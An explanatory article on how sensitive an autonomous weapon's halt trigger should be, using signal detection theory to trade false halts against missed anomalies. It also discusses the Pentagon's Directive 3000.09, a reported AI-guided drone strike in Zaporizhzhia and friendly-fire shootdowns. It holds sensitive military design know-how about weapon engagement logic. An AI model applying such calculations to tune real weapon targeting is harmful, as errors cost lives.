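# How sensitive to make an autonomous weapon's halt trigger: false halts against missed anomalies

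## What is a halt trigger, and in what two ways can it fail?

According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. A halt trigger is a rule in such a weapon's software that stops an engagement, or withholds further fire, when a measured anomaly score passes a threshold. An anomaly is a condition in which the weapon's picture of its target or surroundings is no longer trustworthy, such as when its radar is jammed or its software has labelled an airliner as a missile. After a halt, the weapon holds its fire until a human decides to let it resume, which is called re-authorisation.

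If the threshold is set low, the weapon halts at small irregularities, sometimes during a real attack, and if it is set high, the weapon keeps firing despite warning signs, sometimes at the wrong target. Better sensors and software reduce both problems. But as long as sound and unsound engagements sometimes produce the same score, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

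*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces American weapons with some autonomy back to a homing torpedo of 1943. In the 1980s the US Army introduced the Patriot air-defence system, and the Navy introduced the Aegis combat system for ships. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. Both can also return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

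### One engagement, step by step

This example uses a system of that general type, an automated point defence that protects one ship against anything flying at it. It has a radar, an infrared camera, a short-range missile launcher and one supervising operator. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

The radar detects an object 15 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second, which leaves 50 seconds until impact. The software opens a track, a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. It then classifies the object by comparing its speed, height and radar signature with a library of approved targets. Work describes target-recognition software of this kind, which will not start an attack on anything outside its library. The match with an anti-ship missile scores 0.96, above the threshold of 0.90, so the system declares a target.

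A separate calculation assesses whether that result is reliable. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists the kinds of evidence it could use: sensor health, navigation integrity, data freshness, agreement between sensors, and the position of protected sites. In the example, the infrared camera places the object 400 metres from where the radar places it. The anomaly score is 0.7, above the halt threshold of 0.6, so the system withholds fire.

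In Oktenli's design, a weapon that has lost permission to engage may still navigate, keep its track, reposition or relay data. This reduced set of permissions is the fallback state. The ship's launcher can stay pointed at the object so that resuming takes as little time as possible.

The operator now reviews the case. Detection and scoring took about 5 seconds, and the launcher must fire at least 10 seconds before impact, so the operator has roughly 35 seconds to look at the camera image, check for friendly aircraft, and either re-authorise the engagement or abort it. The operator can be wrong too. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and that human operators had made most of the misidentifications.

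If the two sensors come back into agreement after three seconds and the score falls to 0.5 before the operator has done anything, a naive design would resume firing. The Modern War Institute article argues that a weapon should instead lose permissions at once and regain them slowly, based on persistent evidence, independent corroboration, new operator input or some mix of these. Otherwise, a score that hovers near the threshold would make the weapon switch repeatedly between firing and holding. The article makes proposals about design and testing but reports no trials. The ship in this example follows the strictest version, in which only the operator can end a halt.

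### Two errors whose names are easy to reverse

The trigger can fail in two ways. A false halt is one that occurs when nothing is wrong with the picture. A missed anomaly is a real anomaly that does not cause a halt, so the engagement continues.

| | The system halts | The system continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The picture is sound** | False halt: the operator must re-authorise against the clock, and a real missile may get through | Correct engagement |
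| **An anomaly is present** | Correct halt: a human looks before anything more happens | Missed anomaly: the system may fire at an airliner or a friendly aircraft |

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because the system has two detectors. A positive result from the target classifier means "this is a missile", which favours firing, while a positive result from the anomaly detector means "something is wrong", which favours halting. A false halt is therefore a false positive of the anomaly detector, but the ship may fail to respond to a real attack as a result, which an air-defence officer would call a miss. A missed anomaly is a false negative of the anomaly detector, but the ship may fire a missile at an airliner as a result, which the same officer would call a false positive. An instruction to "cut the false positives" could lead one engineer to raise the halt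 threshold and another to lower it.

Whether a halt trigger has failed depends on the state of the picture when the system halted or failed to halt, not on how the engagement ended. A false halt does no harm to the ship if the operator re-authorises within the 35 seconds. A missed anomaly may end well by luck, if the radar was faulty but the object was a missile anyway. A halt can also be correct even though the ship is hit. For example, an enemy may jam the radar while launching a real missile, so that the picture is untrustworthy but the attack is genuine. Anyone who counts that case as a false halt because a missile was there will overestimate how often the trigger halts falsely.

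### Two thresholds, and two meanings of "sensitivity"

The ship has separate thresholds for declaring a target (0.90 in the example) and for halting (0.6). Raising the declaration threshold makes the system shoot less because fewer engagements begin, whereas raising the halt threshold makes it shoot more because more engagements continue.

A halt trigger is still needed when the declaration threshold is strict, because the match score measures only how closely the data resemble an entry in the library. Corrupt data, or data from a decoy an enemy has shaped for the purpose, can match an entry very closely. A halt also puts a doubtful case in front of a person, which a strict threshold does not do. If the ship's declaration threshold had been 0.97, the object that scored 0.96 would never have become a target, and the system would have held its fire without halting or asking the operator for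 a decision.

"Sensitivity" has two meanings as well. In ordinary speech a sensitive trigger is one that goes off easily. That is the sensitivity setting, and raising it means lowering the halt threshold. In signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise, the word often refers to something else: how well the score separates sound engagements from anomalous ones, wherever the threshold happens to be. A less ambiguous name for this is discriminability, written d′ and read "d-prime". If the scores in sound engagements and in anomalous ones each follow a bell curve of the same width, then

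d′ = (average anomalous score − average sound score) ÷ standard deviation.

With d′ = 2 and the threshold halfway between the two averages, the system halts in about 16% of sound engagements and misses about 16% of anomalies. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation cuts misses to about 2% but causes false halts in half of all sound engagements. If engineers instead add a better infrared camera and d′ rises to 3, the halfway threshold gives about 7% of each error. A commander can change the threshold in a moment, but raising d′ usually takes new sensors, new software or more data, and an enemy with a jammer can reduce d′ again.

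### What the Pentagon's directive requires

A weapon with a human *in the loop* completes a step and waits for a person to act before continuing. A weapon with a human *on the loop* senses, decides and acts by itself while a person supervises and can abort. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised autonomous" categories, though Outlook India cautions that the loop labels are not agreed legal classes. The ship's defence runs with its operator on the loop. A halt puts the operator in the loop for that one engagement, so the threshold determines how often this happens.

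The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, contains a rule like this for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that match commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement." This rule applies to the ship's system, even though the system would probably be exempt from the directive's senior-level review as a supervised defence of a crewed platform against saturation attacks.

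In an annotated copy of the 2023 text, Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes two changes from the 2012 original. The new version replaces the requirement that measures "ensure" this behaviour with the softer standard of "sufficient confidence". It also adds geographic limits on engagements to the original's time limits, and allows for other constraints. The second change brings the rule closer to a halt trigger, because a weapon with an unreliable picture of its surroundings may be unable to tell whether it is still inside its area or shooting at what its commander intended.

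Even so, the clause does not specify how often a weapon may continue when it should have stopped, or how often it may stop unnecessarily. A machine has to determine that it is "unable to do so" through some measurement, and every measurement of this kind produces both errors. Two systems could both comply with the wording while one halted ten times as often as the other. Elsewhere, the directive makes an Under Secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which leaves the numbers to a later process.

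A weapon can seek operator input only if it has a working link and enough time. Work gives the example of LOCAAS, a munition that could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. A data link would have let the munition seek further input, but would have added cost and a new vulnerability. The operator on the ship sits a few metres from the launcher, whereas a munition with no link cannot reach an operator, so a halt can only end the attack.

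The directive's wording may have changed already or may change soon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest update. But according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the new version was therefore 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

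### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Weapons that select their own targets are in use, and one recent case suggests that they have killed civilians. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded, killing three people, including a 19-year-old student. According to a *New York Times* investigation, summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to the petrol station, and an onboard AI system then picked the exact object to attack, probably the propane tanks.

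The deaths and the explosion are well attested. The autonomy is an inference by Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the people who examined the wreckage, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The best account of the evidence is *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Specialists found no antennas for remote control, but a drone on a pre-programmed route would not need them. An unencrypted module containing terrain images and code was stronger evidence. From it, the specialists concluded that the system's makers had trained it to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

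Accounts differ on which drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Digital Trends places one aboard the drone that struck, while Rzeczpospolita reports that journalists saw them in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Nvidia confirmed that the device in a photograph was its product, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its presence shows that a drone could run image recognition, but not that the drone chose a target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that if the findings hold up, the strike is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians.

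*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) overstates the evidence in its headline, because people chose the petrol station. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon is only semi-autonomous if it attacks within a "specific target group" picked by an operator, and one could argue that the tanks at one named station are such a group. Whether or not this drone was fully autonomous, there are other examples of autonomous weapons. Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes for four decades, and according to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukraine's former defence minister says the tests killed no civilians.

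Nothing in the reporting shows that the Zaporizhzhia drone had a halt trigger, and one probably wouldn't have saved the three people. If the investigators are right, the software was searching for propane tanks and flew the drone at them. Its reading of its surroundings may have been accurate until the drone hit the wrong wall. A halt trigger responds when a weapon's reading of its surroundings becomes unreliable, so it offers no protection when the people who programmed the weapon chose to send it to a civilian petrol station.

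## How can the best threshold be calculated?

Signal detection theory gives a formula for the halt threshold. The formula requires estimates of how anomaly scores are distributed in sound and in anomalous engagements, how often anomalies occur, and how much worse a missed anomaly is than a false halt. Engineers developed the theory for radar during the Second World War, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in a 1966 textbook. It has since spread to medicine, weather forecasting and airport security. But Swets wrote in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992) that people in many important fields, such as HIV testing and the inspection of aircraft for dangerous flaws, did not appreciate even the idea of fitting a threshold to the situation.

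### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the designers of the ship's defence system collect anomaly scores from thousands of engagements and later establish which ones were sound. In this example, whose numbers are illustrative, the sound scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The anomalous scores follow N(2,1), so d′ is 2. (The ship's score ran from 0 to 1 earlier, but the choice of scale doesn't matter as long as it keeps the scores in the same order.)

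The two curves overlap, so a score of 1.2 could come from either kind of engagement. Each possible threshold therefore produces both a false-halt rate and a rate of anomalies caught. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the rate of anomalies caught against the false-halt rate for every threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the system along this curve from the bottom left, where it never halts, towards the top right, where it always halts. Better sensors raise the whole curve, so the system catches more anomalies at the same false-halt rate.

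Suppose a buyer is comparing two triggers. One catches 80% of anomalies with 20% false halts, and the other catches 95% with 50% false halts. If both have bell-shaped scores of equal width, d′ is about 1.7 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so they detect anomalies about equally well and differ mainly in where their thresholds are set.

A d′ of 2 is respectable. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a study by Scurich, John and Burns funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reproduces published values of about 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test. Values of 3 or more are rare, but a designer who wants both error rates near 5% needs a d′ above 3, and one who wants them near 1% needs a d′ above 4.5.

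### The rule for halting

Suppose the system measures a score x. Let f₁(x) be the height of the anomalous curve at x and f₀(x) the height of the sound curve. The likelihood ratio is f₁(x)/f₀(x). A ratio of 5 means that anomalous engagements produce this score five times as often as sound ones.

The base rate, p, is the share of engagements in which an anomaly is present. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an anomaly after the measurement equal the odds before it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

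Halting does harm if the picture was sound, and continuing does harm if it wasn't. The expected cost of halting is therefore the probability that the picture is sound times the cost of a false halt. The expected cost of continuing is the probability of an anomaly times the cost of a missed anomaly. The system should halt when continuing has the higher expected cost, which happens when

f₁(x)/f₀(x) > β, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false halt ÷ cost of missed anomaly).

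Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The paper's version also counts the benefits of correct decisions. For a halt trigger, the harm of a false halt is therefore how much worse it is to halt than to continue when the picture is sound, and the harm of a missed anomaly is how much worse it is to continue than to halt when the picture is wrong. If the operator would probably have re-authorised a bad engagement anyway, halting would have prevented less harm, so a missed anomaly counts for less in the formula.

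For the two bell curves above, the likelihood ratio is e^(2x − 2), which increases with the score x. The rule therefore reduces to a single threshold at x = 1 + (ln β)/2. The ratio of harms in the table is the harm of a missed anomaly divided by the harm of a false halt.

| Base rate | Cost ratio | β | Threshold | False halts (share of sound engagements) | Missed (share of anomalies) | Genuine halts |
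|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 1 in 5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.99 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 1 in 37 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 | −0.2 | 58% | 1.4% | 1 in 6 |

The best trigger in the second row misses 56% of anomalies. If a missed anomaly is only ten times as bad as a false halt, and 99 engagements in 100 are sound, a more sensitive trigger would do more harm through extra false halts than it would prevent by catching more anomalies. Anyone who finds a 56% miss rate unacceptable probably thinks a missed anomaly is more than ten times as bad as a false halt.

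Using the wrong threshold can be worse than having no trigger at all. Suppose 100 of 10,000 engagements are anomalous, and each false halt counts as one unit of harm. If a missed anomaly is 10 times as harmful as a false halt, a system that never halts does 1,000 units of harm. The threshold of 2.15 reduces this to about 720. But the threshold of 1.0, which would be correct if a miss were 100 times as harmful, raises it to about 1,740, mostly through nearly 1,600 false halts. If a miss is in fact 100 times as harmful, never halting does 10,000 units of harm, the threshold of 2.15 about 5,700, and the threshold of 1.0 about 3,200.

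A tenfold fall in the base rate moves the threshold almost exactly as far as a tenfold fall in the cost ratio, as the second and third rows show. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply the theory to how far values should affect scientific standards of proof, and conclude that nobody can set a threshold from values without information about base rates. So someone who believes that civilian lives matter far more than a delayed shot still needs the base rate to decide where the weapon should halt.

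### Why most halts are false when anomalies are rare

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 engagements contain 100 anomalies. A threshold of 1.0 catches 84 of them. It also halts 16% of the 9,900 sound engagements, which is about 1,580 false halts. Only one halt in 20 is genuine, even though the trigger classifies 84% of each kind of engagement correctly.

This ratio follows from the costs, because the β rule is equivalent to halting whenever the probability of an anomaly exceeds 1/(1 + cost ratio). At a cost ratio of 100, the system should halt whenever that probability exceeds about 1%, so most of its halts will be false. A trigger may therefore be working as intended even if 19 in 20 halts are unnecessary. Raising d′ to 3 would increase the share of genuine halts, but only to about one in eight.

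Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, works through a similar case for American defence buyers. An imaginary cargo scanner inspects 10,100 items, 100 of which contain a threat. It detects 90 of the threats and raises false alarms on 500 harmless items. Its developers see a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, while its operators find that only 15% of alarms are true. Swets and colleagues describe a more extreme case from airport security, in which the US aviation regulator considered a luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives with a 5% false-alarm rate. Because explosives in luggage are so rare, the scanner would have raised an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true alarm.

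The operators' figure matters because people respond to alarms according to how often those alarms are true. Officials concerned with cockpit warnings have asked whether one true alarm in 20, the same rate as in the ship example, is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Swets and colleagues add that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but no false-alarm rate. A manufacturer can meet such a specification by lowering the threshold.

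Cazares recommends adding a second check after the first. In her example, a more expensive scanner examines only the 590 items that set off the first. It raises 108 alarms, of which 88 (81%) are true, so the two scanners together still catch 88 of the 100 threats. The second scanner does well partly because threats are no longer rare among the items it examines. On the ship, a slower comparison of radar and infrared data could be the second check, before the operator has to look. It would take time, and it would help only if the cause of the first check's error did not also affect the second.

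### Capping one error instead of pricing both

The β rule requires a number for how much worse one error is than the other, and people may never agree on how many delayed defensive shots are as bad as shooting down one airliner. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed setting a limit on one error rate, then making the other as low as possible within that limit. They proved that the best rule still compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. The limit determines the threshold, so nobody needs to decide how much worse one error is or know the base rate.

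In the ship example, capping false halts at 5% puts the threshold at 1.64, and the system misses 36% of anomalies. Capping missed anomalies at 5% instead lowers the threshold to 0.36, and the system halts in 36% of sound engagements. The tradeoff is worse with weaker sensors. Scurich and colleagues calculate that at a d′ of 1, holding one error rate to 1% raises the other to about 90%.

The threshold can be set to keep one kind of error within a fixed limit. Swets and colleagues recommend this method when someone can say that a given false-positive rate is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. The limit can also be a number of errors in a given period instead of a share of cases. *Optimizing systems of threshold detection sensors*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, caps false signals this way because investigating each one uses up resources. For a ship with one supervising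 operator, a limit of two false halts an hour may be easier to justify than a percentage.

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) applies the same method to a simulated munition that searches for a single target among many false ones. Its threshold governs whether the munition declares a target, rather than whether it halts, but the trade-off is similar. When the threshold is chosen only to maximise the chance of hitting the real target, the munition attacks that target 53.5% of the time and a false one 31.8% of the time. Capping false-target attacks at 20% lowers the chance of hitting the real target to 48.3%. The cap therefore prevents more than a third of the wrong attacks but also loses about a tenth of the right ones.

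A cap still implies a cost ratio, even if nobody states it. At a base rate of 1%, a 5% limit on false halts implies that a missed anomaly is about 27 times as bad as a false halt. A 5% limit on missed anomalies implies a ratio of about 360. Caps can also give absurd results when the base rate is very low. If only one engagement in a million were anomalous, the 5% limit on misses would cause about 360,000 false halts in every million engagements and catch, on average, slightly less than one anomaly. A committee that agrees on a cap should therefore calculate the implied cost ratio and check that it can defend that ratio.

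Someone may also want to cap both errors, but with a d′ of 2, no single threshold keeps both below 5%. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, address this by letting a classifier leave some cases undecided. On data about which criminal defendants reoffend, a standard Neyman–Pearson classifier kept one error near its 25% limit but let the other go well above it, while their version typically kept both below 25% among the cases it decided. On the ship, a system could continue below a score of 0.36, halt above 1.64 and leave everything between undecided. It would then falsely halt 5% of sound engagements and wrongly continue 5% of anomalous ones, but 31% of each kind would be undecided.

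### Waiting for more evidence

In the undecided cases, the system could hold fire and take another measurement. Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised the American military during the Second World War, worked out how to do this efficiently. His sequential test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive readings. The system halts if the running product rises above an upper limit, continues the engagement if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading. Wald's limits depend on the error rates that the designer will tolerate:

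upper limit = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-halt rate

lower limit = miss rate ÷ (1 − false-halt rate).

Suppose the ship compares its radar and camera ten times a second, and each comparison is a very weak clue, with a d′ of 0.2. If the readings are independent, 100 of them have a combined d′ of 0.2 × √100 = 2, so a system that always waits ten seconds can hold both error rates to 16%. For the same error rates, Wald's limits are about 5.3 and 0.19, and the sequential test takes about six seconds on average, because it stops early in clear cases.

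In six seconds the object approaching the ship travels 1.8 kilometres, and if the test ends in a halt, the operator has 29 seconds left instead of 35. Six seconds is also only an average, and difficult cases may stay between the limits much longer. A weapon with a deadline needs a rule for what to do if the test hasn't finished by then. Either answer produces errors, so the designer has to include that rule when calculating the error rates. Waiting makes most sense when readings arrive quickly and the target is slow or distant, as with a loitering munition watching a parked vehicle.

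*Real-Time Threat Assessment with Imperfect Sensor Data* (Stanford, 2024), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, develops a related method for a sensor that must watch several places. The sensor looks wherever an attack is most likely to be under way and raises an alarm when the probability there passes that location's threshold. Stanford evaluates such policies in simulation by the chance of detecting an attack in real time and the average time between false alarms.

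### What the formula assumes

All of these methods need some knowledge of the score distributions. A navy can collect plenty of scores from sound engagements in exercises, but most of its anomalous scores will come from faults and jamming that its own engineers staged, and the next real anomaly may be of a different kind. The shape of each distribution matters as well as its average. If anomalous scores spread more widely than sound ones, an unusually low score can also be evidence of an anomaly, perhaps because a decoy produces cleaner data than any real missile would. A single threshold misses these low-scoring anomalies.

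Small samples leave the miss rate uncertain. If a trigger catches all 30 anomalies in a trial, the usual 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still almost 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a robot failure detector, sets the threshold from a few tens of successful demonstrations and warns that the stated false-alarm rate is only indicative. For classifiers that can abstain, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends larger validation sets and thresholds with a statistical safety margin. Both make sense for weapons, though staged anomalies are expensive to produce.

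The formula also uses a single base rate, but anomalies come in clusters. The base rate might be 0.1% on a quiet patrol and 10% during an enemy jamming campaign. That change moves the best threshold from 2.15 to −0.2 (third and fourth rows of the table). A trigger set for the patrol would miss more than half the anomalies during the jamming, while one set for the jamming would halt more than half of all sound engagements on patrol. A threshold based on the average of the two rates would be poor for both.

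The calculation also requires measuring the harm from both kinds of error on a single scale, and it isn't obvious that the deaths of sailors and of airline passengers can be measured this way. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off between errors an inherently subjective value judgement. The theory shows what follows from a given ratio of harms, but not which ratio to use.

The assumption that errors are independent may be the easiest to overlook. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its effect. If the radar and the camera each give a likelihood ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 100 only if their errors are unrelated. If fog or a software fault disturbs both, it could be little more than 10. The same problem affects Wald's test, because 100 readings from one jammed radar may be hardly more informative than one. A fault that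 hides the anomaly in one missile of a salvo will also probably hide it in the rest, so a miss rate of 16% may mean many misses in a single engagement rather than occasional scattered ones.

### When the data in use differ from the test data

Recent experiments suggest how far off a calculated threshold can be. In the one closest to weapons, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues trained image classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy artificial noise added (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). They then built an outlier detector, which measures how far a new image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary images.

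On fresh images made the same way, the four models they examined closely flagged 1.3–1.6%. On simulated images without the noise, they flagged 48–92%, although they classified 91–99% of those images correctly. On real radar images, they flagged 16–32%. If each flag had halted an engagement, a trigger designed for 1% false halts would have halted dozens of times as often on the noise-free images, nearly always unnecessarily. The flags did carry some information, since the models misclassified 22–48% of the real images they flagged and 8–24% of the rest. But at a steeper viewing angle, the model that flagged the most images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is a poor proxy for whether the classifier is wrong. A halt trigger has to detect those errors, so a designer should test its score against actual misidentifications as well as unfamiliar images.

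Shifted data can also make a trigger miss anomalies. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tests detectors on unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones. On an aircraft dataset, several standard detectors that rely on a single score accepted more than 95% of the unknowns that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. One detector avoided this only by rejecting 84% of the familiar aircraft. *VX-One* (2026) tests a perimeter-security classifier by leaving one family of attacks at a time out of its training. In five of seven cases on one dataset, the classifier's median confidence on the missing family was at least 0.999. No fixed threshold worked across all the datasets, and the classifier's developers say the remedy is to recalibrate on current data, because the confidence scores no longer contain the information that a threshold needs.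 *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) finds that image classifiers gradually get worse at choosing which cases to decline as the test images depart further from the training images.

Some statistical guarantees still hold after a limited change in the data. Rava and Gang's error limits hold if the base rate changes, provided that each kind of case keeps producing the same distribution of data. That would help a ship moving from patrol to combat with the same mix of faults, but not one that meets a new type of jammer. Rules with two limits have a further weakness. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) studies such a rule for deciding when an AI model should stop reasoning. If the data shift so that the lower limit discards more correct answers than incorrect ones, the guarantee on the upper limit fails as well. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier proofs that any guarantee that holds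 after a change must either assume something about the change or allow the system not to act in some cases.

One practical response is to make the system more cautious when the data look unfamiliar. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, prepares one threshold for normal data and another for shifted data. After an alarm it uses the stricter of the two, so detecting a shift can make the system abstain more but never less. For a weapon, this would reduce missed anomalies in unfamiliar conditions but cause more false halts, which is reasonable if a missed anomaly is much worse than a false halt, but reckless if the ship is under heavy attack.

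Another response is to let the system adjust its own threshold as data arrive. Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, reports in the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that thresholds fixed on training data produced on average 1.94 times the intended rate of false alarms across 96 settings with images, text and documents. But he also proves that any method of adjusting the threshold with only unlabelled data has a limit. Harmless drift and real anomalies can produce identical streams of scores, so a system that controls false alarms in the first case must miss some anomalies in the second. On the ship, salt on the camera lens and a subtle enemy decoy might raise the scores in the same way.

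Someone has to establish afterwards whether the weapon's picture was sound in order to tell false halts from correct ones and missed anomalies from normal engagements. A navy can do this fairly easily for halts, since an operator has already looked at each one. But the missed anomalies are all among the engagements that continued, which nobody reviews unless someone orders it. Without regular checks on a sample of those engagements, the navy would know its number of false halts quite well but would have to guess both its miss rate and the base rate in the formula.

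## What does each error cost, and who suffers it?

The threshold formula requires a cost ratio as well as a base rate. Even a navy that reviewed every engagement could not get that ratio directly from its records, but it could estimate the parts of each cost separately.

### What a false halt costs

A false halt does serious harm only if an attack is under way and the delay lets it succeed, so

expected cost of a false halt = chance that the attack is real × added chance that it gets through × harm if it does.

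The first term is below 1 even when the weapon's picture of the situation is accurate, because the object may be a reconnaissance drone or a missile heading for another ship. It is still likely to be high when the weapon is defending a ship. For a munition circling a parked rocket launcher, the equivalent is the chance that the launcher fires or drives off during the halt, which is usually small if the halt lasts half a minute.

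The second term depends on time. If the radar of the ship in the earlier example detects the missile at 25 kilometres instead of 15, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in about 83 seconds. Subtracting 5 seconds for detection and scoring and the last 10 before impact leaves the ship 68 seconds in which to fire. A 20-second halt takes up 29% of that time, and the missile travels 6 kilometres during the halt.

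The ship gets fewer shots when it has less time. Suppose it fires one interceptor at a time, takes 20 seconds to fire each one and check the result, and has an independent 70% chance of hitting with each shot. Suppose also that the interceptors can reach the missile as soon as the radar detects it. These numbers are invented, like the others for this ship.

| Incoming object | Time to impact | Shots without a halt | Shots after a 20-second halt | Chance that it gets through |
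|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 83 s | 4 | 3 | rises from 0.8% to 2.7% |
| 300 m/s, detected at 15 km | 50 s | 2 | 1 | rises from 9% to 30% |
| 900 m/s, detected at 25 km | 28 s | 1 | 0 | rises from 30% to 100% |
| 50 m/s, detected at 25 km | 500 s | 25 | 24 | negligible either way |

The same halt adds 1.9 percentage points of risk in the first row and 21 in the second, eleven times as much. It removes all defence against the fast missile.

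The problem is worse when several missiles arrive at once, because the operator has to review the halts one at a time. If four missiles are detected together at 25 kilometres, each causes a halt, and the operator takes 20 seconds over each, the decision on the fourth comes 85 seconds after detection, two seconds after that missile has hit the ship.

The risk to the ship also depends on what the launcher does while it waits. The first row is based on a fallback state in which the launcher keeps tracking the missile and can fire as soon as the operator re-authorises. If the launcher dropped the track and needed 10 more seconds to find the missile, the ship would get two shots instead of three, and the chance of the missile hitting the ship would be 9% instead of 2.7%.

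A second layer of defence can also reduce the risk that a halt adds. If the ship has a gun that stops 60% of whatever gets past the interceptors, the halt in the 15-kilometre case adds 8.4 percentage points of risk instead of 21. This works only if the gun keeps running when the launcher halts and does not depend on the same faulty radar. But a gun that keeps running could also fire at the airliner the halt was meant to protect. A short-range gun is less likely to do this, since few airliners come that close to a warship.

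### What a missed anomaly costs

A missed anomaly does harm when the object is something the weapon should not attack and a person, given the chance, would have recognised it. Suppose the ship's picture is wrong, and there is a 10% chance that the object is an airliner with 150 people aboard and a 90% chance that it is a real missile, launched under cover of jamming. The operator would recognise an airliner 80% of the time. If the ship's fire would bring the airliner down, missing the anomaly adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 150 = 12 expected deaths. Continuing also avoids a delay in the 90% of cases where the missile is real, so the expected harm from that delay must be subtracted.

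The 12 deaths are for a single engagement. If the cause is a software fault or a bad assumption, the weapon may repeat the mistake until someone notices. If r is the chance, after each wrong attack, that nobody notices before the next one, the expected number of wrong attacks is 1/(1 − r). That is two attacks if r is 50% and ten if r is 90%.

A crew can repeat an error quickly. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg, accompanying an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at the carrier's jets, destroying one and narrowly missing another. Both aviators from the destroyed jet ejected and survived, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) summarises the Navy's investigation, which put both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. and found the incident entirely avoidable. The investigation blamed established patterns of miscommunication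 and oversight, along with rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. People made this mistake, but an automated system with a 20-second firing cycle would leave a supervisor just as little time to prevent a second shot.

The victim may also take the error for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If shooting down an airliner had a 1% chance of starting a clash that killed 5,000 people, that would add 50 expected deaths to the 150 aboard. Nobody can estimate this probability well, and small changes in it could outweigh everything else in the calculation. It probably depends on who the victim is, how tense relations are, and how quickly the side that fired admits the mistake.

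### Three American jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighter-bombers were shot down over Kuwait. According to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, Kuwaiti air defences hit them by mistake during combat that included Iranian aircraft, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely.

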